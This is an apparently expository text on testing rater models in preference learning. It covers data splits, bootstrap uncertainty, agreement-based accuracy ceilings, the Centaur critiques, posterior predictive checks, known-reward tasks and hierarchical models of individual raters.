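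Information also leaks when the same raters appear in the training and test sets. Fitting a position bias for each rater will improve predictions of those raters' other labels but not predictions for new raters. To test generalisation to new prompts and new raters at once, the team can hold out 20% of each and test only on the labels where a held-out rater judged a held-out prompt. If every rater has judged every prompt, these are 4% of the labels. Another 64% are available for training, and the remaining 32% have to be left out because they share a rater or a prompt with the test set. Rotating the held-out blocks lets the team test on every label once.

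A team should at least hold out whole prompts, because the policy will answer prompts that no rater has seen. Splitting by date, with the later labels held out, also tests whether the rater model stays accurate if raters change how they judge. A random split hides such drift because it lets the model use June's labels to predict May's. Later labels also tend to compare answers from a newer policy, so testing on them shows whether the rater model still works on the kind of answers that training produces.

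### How certain is the winner?

Researchers should compare two models on the same held-out labels, using the difference in log loss on each label. Suppose the differences average 0.010 over 2,000 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the labels were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.0045, putting the average 2.2 standard errors from zero.

But suppose 20 raters gave 100 labels each, and two labels from one rater have correlated differences, with a correlation ρ of only 0.05. With $m$ labels per rater, the correlation multiplies the variance of the average by

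$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95.$$

The standard error becomes 0.011, which is larger than the lead, so the comparison is inconclusive. More labels from the same 20 people would hardly help. Labels on the same prompt have the same problem, because an odd prompt can favour one model for everyone who judges it.

A bootstrap can account for variation across both raters and prompts. The team draws raters and prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the difference between the models' scores using the labels those raters gave to those prompts, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the difference varies. For neural networks, the team should also retrain each model with several random seeds, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than two different models do.

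### A ceiling from agreement between raters

Wilson and Collins warn that with noisy choices, nobody knows the best score a model could reach, so a winning model that predicts only 72% of labels correctly may be better than it seems. Agreement between raters gives at least a range for the best possible score.

For a given pair of answers, let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the more popular one, so $p \ge 1/2$. A model that doesn't know who the rater is does best by always predicting the more popular answer, which is correct with probability $p$. As before, two random raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

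For the lower bound, note that $1-p$ is never larger than $p$. Therefore

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \;\le\; p^2 + p(1-p) \;=\; p.$$

This holds on every pair, so the best possible accuracy is at least the average agreement rate.

For the upper bound, rewrite the agreement rate as

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

If raters agree 73% of the time on average, as in OpenAI's 2022 work, the average of $(p-\frac12)^2$ is 0.115. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so $p$ is on average at most 0.5 + √0.115, which is the 84% limit given earlier. In general, with an average agreement rate of $A$,

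$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2A-1}.$$

The highest possible accuracy depends on how rater disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is 73%. If they split 84–16 on every pair, it is 84%. A model with 72% accuracy is one percentage point below the limit in the first case and twelve points below it in the second. The lowest possible log loss is 0.37 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. It is lower in the first because a model can predict the unanimous pairs with certainty.

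A model that knows who the rater is can exceed this ceiling if raters persistently disagree with each other. In the earlier example, different raters agreed 60% of the time and raters agreed with themselves 75% of the time. By the same formula, the highest possible accuracy is 60–72% without the rater's identity and 75–85% with it.

Several labels per pair can narrow the range, but teams can easily overestimate the ceiling this way. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and reports a human ceiling of 74.1%. It describes this figure as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula computes the larger side's share of all five votes. Because this counts the rater's own vote as part of the majority, five raters choosing at random would score 69% on average.

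If the pairs that *TASTE* calls split are those with a 3–2 vote, its published figures imply that two designers agree about 58% of the time. The best possible accuracy for predicting a new designer's choice is then between 58% and 69%. Predicting a panel's majority is easier because individual noise partly cancels out. If 69% of designers favoured the same design in every pair, which would roughly reproduce the published votes, a model that always picked the favoured design would match the majority of five about 83% of the time. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as probable leakage, so it could reject a model that had none.

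*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses a better procedure, which splits each item's raters into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores models on the other. This removes the bias from counting the same vote twice, but the estimate is too low when the groups are small. With three raters in the first group and a true split of 84–16, their majority predicts another rater 79% of the time, below the true ceiling of 84%. The paper therefore treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign of leakage, mismatched methods or an underestimated ceiling, never of superhuman performance.

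### Flexible predictors and the case of Centaur

An agreement ceiling shows how much a rater model might be missing but not what it is missing. For that, a team can train a flexible network to predict labels as well as possible, without separating the reward from the rater's choice rule. If the network's held-out log loss is 0.50 and the rater model's is 0.60, the labels contain predictable patterns that the rater model doesn't capture. (The network's score isn't a true limit, because a better network may exist.)

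In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular tasks, and it did better in all but one experiment. The significance tests treat about a million responses as independent, although they come from roughly 6,000 people. The gap is large and consistent enough that it would probably still be significant if the tests accounted for this.

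The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments it had not seen. When a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, the log losses were 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model. When a familiar choice between two slot machines gained a third machine, the losses were 0.42 and 0.98. Guessing among three options gives 1.10, so the cognitive model, with parameters from the two-machine task, did only slightly better than chance. The size of one model's lead over another can therefore depend heavily on what the researchers hold out.

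In one case study, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simpler model. People chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers started with a rule generated by a language model, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit worse than Centaur, with an AIC of 181.7 against 72.5. In the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. This lowered the AIC to 71.7, which matches Centaur, and people can understand the resulting model. A team could improve a simple rater model in the same way by reading the comparisons that only a neural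 network predicts well.

Researchers dispute how much of Centaur's lead reflects an understanding of the tasks. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that splitting the data by participant puts cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists normally fit these models to some of a person's choices and test them on that person's other choices. Binz and colleagues instead gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants in an experiment, while Centaur could adapt to a new participant by reading their earlier choices.

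Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in those earlier choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the researchers removed the choice history. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. With the instructions deleted, or replaced by an order to always answer "J", it still beat the cognitive models on all four. With everything deleted except the choices themselves, it beat them on two. This last result is the strongest evidence that Centaur relied on choice patterns, because the other versions still described each trial and its outcome. But Centaur predicted better with the original text, so it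 was using some of the task information.

Namazova and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices instead of predicting the next human one. In a task where the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through, some runs never switched machines. People usually repeat their last choice, so a model can predict their choices well without learning why they eventually switch. On another task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce how people's choices change with the number of trials left.

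A team can use a predictor like Centaur as a ceiling on accuracy without a theory of how people think, so two objections made on principle don't rule out this use. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't. The finding about choice histories matters more. If a network is given a rater's last 50 labels and the rater model isn't, the gap between their accuracies may mostly reflect a habit, such as clicking on the left. The team should give both models the same information before concluding that the rater model has missed something people value.

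### When better prediction meant a less faithful model

Nobody knows how the participants in Centaur's data made their choices, so Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, used simulated participants whose choice rules were known. In one task they chose 200 times among four options whose payouts drifted. In the other they searched eight five-by-five grids for high payouts, with 20 choices per grid. A weight $w$, set to seven values from 0 (only habit) to 1 (only reward), controlled how much their choices depended on habit and on the rewards they had received. The habit was to repeat or avoid the last choice in the first task and to stay nearby in the second.

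Xie trained several networks on these choices, including a fine-tuned Llama, along with a simple learning model that adjusts an option's value after each reward. He then replaced each test participant's past rewards with those of another participant, left the past choices unchanged, and measured how much each model's predictions changed. Because he knew the true rule, he could calculate the correct change. The table gives the results for $w$ = 1. The response error is the average mismatch between the change in a model's choice probabilities and the correct change.

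| Model | Log loss, four options | Response error, four options | Log loss, grids | Response error, grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.356 | 0 | 1.841 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 | 1.946 | 0.368 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 | 2.182 | 0.487 |

In the four-option task, Llama predicted choices much better than the simple model, but its predictions responded less faithfully to the change in rewards. Swapping the rewards raised the true rule's log loss by 2.07 and Llama's by only 0.19. A researcher who looked only at Llama might conclude that rewards hardly mattered to these participants, when in fact rewards determined all their choices except some random ones. The discrepancy arises because someone who keeps choosing an option has probably been doing well with it, so a network can predict the next choice from past choices without using the rewards much. A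 version of Llama given no rewards still had a log loss of 0.475, far better than the 1.386 from guessing.

In the grid task, Llama was better on both measures, so flexible models aren't always less faithful. The two scores simply measure different things.

Xie also checked whether model comparison could identify the rule behind a participant's choices. For ten grid-task participants at each weight, he fitted a habit-only model, a reward-only model and a mixture to the first six grids, then tested them on the last two. At weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, BIC chose the correct model for all ten participants. The mixture was the correct model at 0.1 and 0.9, but BIC chose the habit-only model for six of the ten at 0.1 and the reward-only model for eight at 0.9. Held-out log loss also sometimes failed to pick the correct model, though Xie gives no counts.

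This is probably because a weak component changes few choices. The mixture has four parameters and the reward-only model has two, so with 120 choices per person, BIC favors the mixture only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 4.8. Testing on held-out data imposes no explicit penalty, but extra parameters add estimation error, and a slightly wrong model with two well-estimated parameters can predict better than the true model with four poorly estimated ones. With only forty test choices, chance can also affect the result a lot. The check was small and covered only models that are special cases of one another, but it is still a warning for teams that want to detect a weak bias from a few dozen labels per rater.

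### Equal log loss, opposite rewards

Xie's models differed in how well they predicted judgments, but the two accounts of length in the running example always have the same log loss on ordinary comparisons. One account assigns the higher reward to A and the other to B, but log loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on how a model divides the length effect between value and bias. Holding out prompts, raters or dates therefore won't distinguish the two accounts.

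A new elicitation condition can distinguish the tied models if they predict different responses to it. For the padded answers described earlier, the bias model predicts that raters will prefer the padded version 73% of the time, and the value model predicts an even split.

| Held-out labels | Log loss if the model treats length as a value | Log loss if the model treats length as a bias |
|---|---|---|
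| The ordinary pair A and B | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Padded pairs, when length is really a bias | 0.693 | 0.582 |
| Padded pairs, when length is really a value | 0.693 | 0.813 |

The correct model's log loss is lower by at least 0.11 per padded label, so 50 such labels are usually enough. But if the team mixes those 50 labels with 5,000 ordinary ones and reports a single average, the difference shrinks to 0.001 and looks like a tie. The team should report the log loss for each condition separately.

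The team also has to hold out all the padded pairs. It should fit both models to ordinary labels and record their predictions for the padded pairs before looking at the results. If it refits the value model with a free parameter for padding, that model can match any win rate, and the test can no longer distinguish the two models.

In a third possible model, raters enjoy long answers for their own sake, padding included. This model also predicts 73% on the padded pairs, so we can't use these labels to distinguish it from bias. Having raters check every claim before choosing, as suggested earlier, might separate the two. A should still win 38% of the time against B if raters enjoy length, but 73% if the length effect comes from skimming and careful checking removes it.

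## Testing whether the best model is good enough

A comparison on held-out labels always has a winner, even if every candidate describes the raters badly. Agreement between raters gives only a rough idea of how far the winner falls short, so a team also has to test whether the winner describes the raters well enough. The team can check the model against patterns in the real labels, but the two accounts of length would reproduce those patterns equally well, so the team also needs separate evidence about the reward.

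### Comparing simulated labels with real ones

In a posterior predictive check, a team simulates labels from the fitted model and looks for patterns in the real labels that the simulated ones lack. For preference labels, it works roughly like this:

1. Choose a few statistics before looking at the results.
2. Draw parameter values from the posterior distribution. For a model without one, refit it to a random resample of the raters and use those values.
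3. Simulate a label for every real judgment, keeping the same raters, pairs, order and repeats.
4. Calculate the statistics with the same code for simulated and real labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and see where each real value falls among the simulated ones.

If $y$ stands for the real labels and θ for the parameters, the simulated labels come from

$$p(y^{\text{sim}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{sim}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta.$$

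Suppose that a team has fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one reward for all raters, a weighted sum of accuracy and length. The results might look like this:

| Statistic | Judgments | Simulated labels (95% range) | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer shown first wins | 5,000 | 49–51% | 54% |
| The longer answer wins when accuracy is equal and the lengths differ by 2 | 200 | 67–79% | 74% |
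| One rater's choices among three answers, with rewards one point apart, form a cycle | 300 sets of three | 9–17% | 6% |
| A rater repeats the same choice | 500 | 56–64% | 75% |
| The favoured answer wins on medical pairs where the model gives it 73% | 400 | 69–77% | 62% |

The model fails on four of the five. The first failure calls for a position bias. The cycles and the repeats probably have one cause: individual raters are more consistent than the model assumes, so some of what it treats as noise is persistent disagreement between people. (Memory could also explain the repeats.)

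The medical result suggests a lower β on those questions. The team would have missed this if it had only checked calibration across all topics combined. If the favoured answer won 62% of such pairs in medicine and 88% in jokes, the average would be 75%, which looks fine. A reward network can also hide the problem by shrinking its reward differences on medical prompts until the win rates match.

The model passes on length, but this row is the least informative because fitting sets the weight on length to match the raters' choices. A harder test is whether the preference grows with the length difference as the model predicts. A weight of 0.5 implies that an equally accurate answer wins 62% of the time if it is longer by 1 and 95% if it is longer by 6. If raters actually choose the answer that is longer by 6 only 75% of the time, the model overestimates the appeal of very long answers, and a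 policy trained on it will probably write them.

The direction of cycles also helps distinguish a Bradley–Terry rater from one with truly cyclic preferences. A Bradley–Terry rater's cycles are equally likely to run in either direction, whereas truly cyclic preferences would produce cycles mostly in one direction.

These checks are somewhat lenient if the team fits and checks the model on the same labels. The team can avoid this by simulating labels for held-out prompts.

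### Models that predict well and behave wrongly

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins) describes an example from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017). A simulated learner chooses repeatedly between two options, and partway through, the good option becomes the bad one. The learner gradually notices and switches. The researchers fit two models to its choices. One ignores rewards and tends to repeat earlier choices. The other considers only the last trial, repeating its choice after a win and switching after a loss.

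The model that ignores rewards fits better on every quantitative measure, because the learner usually repeats its last choice. But when this model generates its own choices, it cannot produce the reversal, the main behaviour the task is meant to study. It predicts well only because it receives the learner's real history before each prediction, so after the learner switches, it predicts that the learner will repeat the new choice.

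Wilson and Collins conclude that the model should be discarded despite its better fit. They don't endorse the other model either, because its worse fit suggests that it lacks something important, and a better model probably exists.

When raters make separate comparisons of chatbot answers, one label has little effect on the next, so simulating labels usually gives similar results to predicting them one at a time. The results can differ when a model uses a rater's previous labels, as Centaur did with people's earlier choices. A team should then simulate each rater's whole session, feeding the model its own previous labels instead of the real ones.

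A fitted model can also do too well in simulation. In another example from Wilson and Collins, a learner sees one of three symbols and picks one of three actions. One action is right for two of the symbols, another is right for the third, and the last is always wrong. A "blind" learner ignores the symbols and learns only which action tends to be rewarded. A "state-based" learner learns which action to take for each symbol. Wilson and Collins set the parameters so that both learners improved at about the same rate.

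They then fitted the state-based model to both learners. It gave a higher average probability to the blind learner's choices than to the state-based learner's, even though it correctly described only the state-based learner, because the blind learner was less noisy and so easier to predict. Simulating the model revealed the mismatch. With the parameters fitted to the blind learner, it learned the task much better than the blind learner had, whereas its learning curve roughly matched the state-based learner's when it used the parameters fitted to that learner.

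Something similar could happen with raters who judge answers only by length. Suppose that longer answers in the training pairs are almost always more accurate, and a team fits a model in which raters judge accuracy. The fit is excellent, with a weight of 1.5 on accuracy. On new pairs where the answers are equally long but one is more accurate by 1 unit, the simulated raters pick the better answer 82% of the time, while the real raters pick it 50% of the time.

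### Changing the rater but not the reward

A model can reproduce every pattern in the labels and still assign the wrong part of them to the reward. One way to test the division is to change something that should affect only one part. Psychologists call this a test of selective influence. For example, a time limit should make raters noisier without changing which answers are good. If so, β falls and the reward stays the same, and for every pair,

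$$\ell_{\text{hurried}}(A,B) = \frac{\beta_{\text{hurried}}}{\beta_{\text{unhurried}}}\;\ell_{\text{unhurried}}(A,B),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of choosing A. Plotted against each other, the two sets of log-odds should lie on a straight line through zero.

In the running example, unhurried raters choose A 38% of the time. If hurrying halves β, the weights on accuracy and length both halve, and raters choose A 44% of the time. But if hurried raters skim more, the weight on accuracy might fall from 1 to 0.5 while the weight on length rises from 0.5 to 0.6. They would then choose A only 21% of the time, which a lower β can't explain. The team can test whether hurrying changes only β by fitting one model with a shared reward and two values of β, fitting another with a separate reward for each condition, and comparing the two models' held-out log loss.

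Time pressure may affect more than β. Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, separate three possible effects on people choosing between gambles: they may become less consistent, change how much risk they like, or change their strategy. Only the first corresponds to a fall in β. The same problem arises in experiments that load people's memory while they choose. In some, choices mainly become noisier, while in others, people's risk aversion changes.

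Time pressure also seems to have changed people's strategy in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), where participants made judgments with advice from an AI. Under time pressure, they relied more on the advice and were slightly less accurate (a coefficient of −0.03, with a credible interval from −0.06 to −0.01). If a team's raters see an AI's critique of each answer, a time limit could therefore bias their labels towards the AI's opinion as well as add noise.

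A team should also check that the manipulation changed β, because if it didn't, a stable reward is no evidence that the model separates the reward from β. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), a visible timer cut the average decision time from 63 to 41 seconds for people working without AI. Their accuracy was 0.58 without the timer and 0.59 with it, but the standard errors were 0.05 and 0.04, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of several percentage points.

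The same approach works for beliefs. When Dandekar and colleagues primed people about an agent's abilities, they presumably didn't change what people wanted the agent to achieve. But a standard model fitted before and after the priming would have to represent the shift in preferences as a change in reward.

A model that passes a selective-influence test may still mistake a bias for a value. The test can only detect a bias that responds to the manipulation differently from the rest of the judgment. For example, if a time limit halves the effects of both accuracy and length, the log-odds stay on the line whether raters value length or are biased toward it.

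### Tasks with a known reward

A more direct test uses tasks where the team already knows which outputs are good. For a chatbot, these could be maths problems or pairs of answers where an editor has planted a factual error in one. The team should report separately how the learned reward does when the wrong answer is longer, because a pooled score would partly hide a length bias.

Researchers who train simulated robots can go further, because the tasks come with a hand-written reward. They usually also use this reward to generate the labels, with a program that always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute this reliance on synthetic feedback to the cost and complexity of studies with real people.

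*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2024) compared synthetic labels with those of 2,033 people from 46 countries. The participants watched pairs of clips of a two-legged figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. In the first round, the people and the program labelled the same clips, and the researchers trained policies on each set of labels. They scored the policies on the hand-written reward, where 1 meant as good as a policy trained directly on that reward.

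| Task | Human and synthetic labels match | Policy score from human labels | Policy score from synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Human labels produced better policies at this stage than labels calculated from the same reward used for scoring. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The early clips were mostly random flailing, and the crowd often judged two of them equal, but the calculated labels never included ties. Every majority tie therefore counted as a mismatch, so the 58% doesn't mean that people were wrong about the other 42%.

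Agreement among the raters was no better a guide to how well the policy would do. Training only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random 100 pairs. The running score rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.08. A team that based its pass mark on either kind of agreement would have learned little about the policy.

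*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) found larger differences between human and simulated ratings. Its theory assumes that each rating covers its own range of total reward, without noise. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They chose how many rating levels to use and used between 4 and 12, with some levels containing a single clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar total reward, which a simulated rater that followed the theory's assumption would not do.

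This rater model would clearly fail a posterior predictive check, but policies trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. This can happen because, as the researchers show, their method fits each clip's average rating when ratings are noisy, so it still ranks the clips correctly if better clips get higher ratings on average. A failed check therefore isn't always a reason to reject the reward.

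Kharyal and colleagues take the scatter as a sign that people have preferences the hand-written reward doesn't capture. The scatter could equally be noise, and only repeated ratings of the same clips would show which.

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors. It lists 22 that did and 23 that didn't, but one paper appears in both groups, so the share could be exactly half. The median number of participants was 19 among the 18 studies that reported it. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts. The review excluded work on language models, where human labels are much more common, so it mostly describes research on robots and games.

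Even when researchers recruit people, the instructions can make the known reward easy to recover. In Muslimani and Taylor's experiment, 12 people compared clips of attempts to balance a pole on a cart, and the method did about as well with their labels as with simulated ones. But the researchers had told the participants that a clip in which the pole swung higher was better. A good result then partly shows that people can follow instructions. It doesn't show how they judge when nobody can tell them what a good answer looks like, which is when a team most needs a learned reward.

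### Slower and better-informed judgments

If there is no answer key, a team can compare the learned reward with the judgments of people who have more time and information than the original raters, such as specialists who look up each claim, run the code and discuss difficult cases. A few hundred pairs are affordable even at specialist rates.

How severe this test is depends largely on which pairs the team chooses. As in the simulations, a reward with a length bias would look nearly perfect on pairs like those in training, so the team should oversample pairs in which a suspected bias and the suspected value favor different responses, such as A and B in the running example.

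Extra time alone may not help. In the timer experiment above, the people who took 63 seconds were no more accurate than those who took 41. The specialists need something the first raters lacked, such as sources, tools or a second opinion, and the team should confirm the advantage on items with known answers.

If the learned reward agrees with the specialists, hurried reading is probably not distorting it much. But the specialists may share other biases with the original raters, such as a preference for confident prose. They may also value different things than the original raters do. A medical expert might prefer a precise answer that most patients would find useless, and in that case the expert's disagreement with the reward wouldn't show that the reward was wrong.

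### What the trained policy does

All the tests so far can use answers the team already has, but training produces new ones. The most relevant test is therefore to train a policy and examine its outputs.

Metcalf and colleagues' full experiment illustrates the danger. Their policies received labels in ten rounds, the last after 190,000 training steps, and then trained for another 310,000 steps with no new labels. Up to that last round, policies trained on human and synthetic labels had almost identical scores on each task. Afterwards they diverged:

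| Task | Human labels, up to 190,000 steps | Synthetic labels, up to 190,000 steps | Human labels, afterwards | Synthetic labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The researchers suggest that people could no longer guide the policy once its behaviour resembled the target, so the reward generalised poorly to similar behaviour that nobody had labelled. This problem was hard to detect from the labels. On the standing task, where the gap became widest, agreement between human and synthetic labels rose slightly towards the end, and raters agreed with one another more than at the start.

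The scores also did not reflect a problem that was obvious on video. In the example shown, the policy trained to walk is running, with both feet off the ground, even though human-trained policies scored 0.80 on the walking task. A known reward can be incomplete too, so someone should look at the outputs as well as the scores.

If the policy is a language model, the team can save copies of it at several points in training and have careful judges, ideally ones who supplied none of the training labels, compare their answers with those of the starting model. If a copy's answers are longer by 4 but no more accurate, a reward with a weight of 0.5 on length predicts that the copy's answers will win 88% of the time. If the judges split evenly, 100 comparisons are more than enough to show the discrepancy. Passing this test covers only the sampled prompts and the training so far, and with more training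 the policy could still learn to exploit flaws in the reward that this copy hadn't reached.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

No model passes every check, and Wilson and Collins say there is no rule of thumb for when one is good enough. A team that decides after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse whatever its favourite model gets wrong. Some psychology journals address this with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the analysis plan before anyone collects the data. A team can do the same internally by writing down beforehand the statistics it will check, the pass mark for each and what it will do if the model fails.

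Statistical significance is a poor criterion for deciding whether a model is good enough. With 100,000 labels, the 95% range for how often the first answer wins extends only about 0.3 percentage points either side of 50%, so a harmless rate of 50.5% would fail. With 50 labels, a harmful rate of 60% would pass. If a team checks 20 independent statistics against 95% ranges, even a perfect model has a 64% chance of failing at least one check.

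It makes more sense to work backwards from the policy. Suppose that two answers are equally good and the starting model gives them equally often. The team decides that training on a flawed reward may shift this to 60–40 at most. An error of ε in the reward difference multiplies the odds by $e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$, so the largest tolerable error is

$$\varepsilon = \tau \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41\,\tau.$$

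| Drift penalty τ | Tolerable reward error | Tolerable error in the win rate | Labels needed to measure it that precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 10 points | About 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 4 points | About 600 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1 point | About 9,600 |

The last column gives the number of independent labels at which the 95% margin of error equals the tolerable error. The model should pass only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerable range, which in practice takes more labels than that. If the interval crosses one limit, the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more data before it can pass the model.

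These win rates have to come from tests that are relevant to the reward, such as specialists' verdicts or padded answers, not from ordinary comparisons. If the model fails and the team repairs it, the next test needs fresh labels because the team fitted the repair to the old ones. If the team can't afford the labels needed for τ = 0.1, it can train with a stronger penalty. A larger error is then acceptable, but the policy has less room to improve.

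## Modelling differences between individual raters

A rater model can pass these tests for the whole pool of raters and still be wrong about each individual rater. Repeated judgments show how much raters persistently disagree, but not why. Suppose one rater prefers the accurate answer A and another prefers the longer answer B. The second rater may value thoroughness. Or they may be tired, click whichever answer comes first, take "helpful" to mean "reassuring", or read only the first paragraph.

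If A appears first, the log-odds that rater $j$ prefers it are

$$\ell_j(A,B) = \beta_j\,[r_j(A) - r_j(B)] + b_j,$$

where each rater now has a personal inverse temperature, reward and position bias.

| What differs between raters | Where it enters | Sign of it in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Values | $r_j$ | Lasting disagreement, mostly on pairs that trade one quality for another |
| Consistency | $\beta_j$ | Some raters contradict themselves more often but lean the same way |
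| Position bias | $b_j$ | Swapping the order changes some raters' choices more than others' |
| Reading of the instructions | $r_j$ | Disagreement shrinks when the team spells out the criterion |
| Decision rule | The formula itself | No parameter values reproduce the rater's choices |

Values and readings of the instructions enter in the same place, so ordinary labels can't distinguish them.

### What averaging hides

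Suppose two raters share a reward function that scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C. Both follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but one has a β of 3 and the other a β of 0.3.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater (β = 3) | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Erratic rater (β = 0.3) | 57% | 57% | 65% |
| Both pooled | 76% | 76% | 82% |

If A beats B and B beats C, each 76% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 91% of the time. In the pooled labels, A beats C only 82% of the time, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.82 instead of zero. A team that ran this loop check would reject the Bradley–Terry model, even though it describes each rater separately perfectly well.

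This happens because an average of logistic curves isn't a logistic curve. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the reward model learns from the pooled win probability

$$\bar p(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_j(A \succ B).$$

Averaging can also hide how raters change over time. For example, ten raters might each choose the warmer answer half the time until strain affects them, and 90% of the time afterwards. If one of them switches each week, the pooled rate climbs by 4 points a week, from 50% to 90%. Each rater changed abruptly, but the average looks as if all ten were drifting gradually. A team that corrected everyone's labels a little more each week would adjust labels from raters who hadn't switched yet and correct too little for those who had.

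To avoid these mistakes, a team should run its checks on each rater's labels as well as on the pooled labels. But most raters supply too few labels to fit a separate model to each rater.

### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

A hierarchical model gives each rater their own parameters but assumes that these come from a shared population distribution. For position bias, the assumed distribution is usually normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The model estimates $m$ and $s$ from all the raters together, then uses them to improve the estimate of each rater's bias.

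Suppose a rater has judged 100 pairs in which each answer had about an even chance. Each label contributes information of $p(1-p) = 0.25$ about the bias, so 100 labels contribute 25, and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. If the true biases have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability of the rater's estimate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.04} = 0.69.$$

This is the share of the variation between raters' estimates that reflects real differences. The hierarchical estimate moves from the group mean towards the rater's own result by the same share:

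$$\hat b_j = m + 0.69\,(b_j^{\text{observed}} - m).$$

With a group mean of zero, an observed bias of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.35. The predicted chance that this rater picks the first of two equally good answers falls from 62% to 59%. Shrinkage makes sense because an unusually large observed bias is probably partly due to chance.

With ten labels, very little of the observed bias remains:

| Labels per rater | Standard error | Reliability | An observed 0.5 becomes | Spread of raw estimates | Spread of shrunken estimates |
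|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

(The formula is only rough for ten labels. A rater who picks the first answer all ten times has an infinite raw estimate, so it is better to fit the full model to everyone's labels at once.)

It is a common mistake to judge how much raters differ by the spread of their individual estimates, shown in the last two columns. The true spread is 0.3 in every row, but with ten labels per rater, the spread of the raw estimates is more than twice that and the spread of the shrunken estimates is less than half. The team should instead report the model's estimate of $s$, whose precision depends on both the number of raters and the number of labels from each. With ten labels from each of 1,000 raters, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 0.22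 to 0.36. With ten labels from each of 50 raters, it includes zero.

Shrinkage also reduces the average error while increasing the error for unusual raters. A rater whose true bias is 1 will get an estimate of about 0.18 from ten labels. This does little harm when the parameter is a position bias, but if it is the weight a rater puts on, say, religious sensitivity, the model will treat a committed minority as slightly unusual members of the majority.

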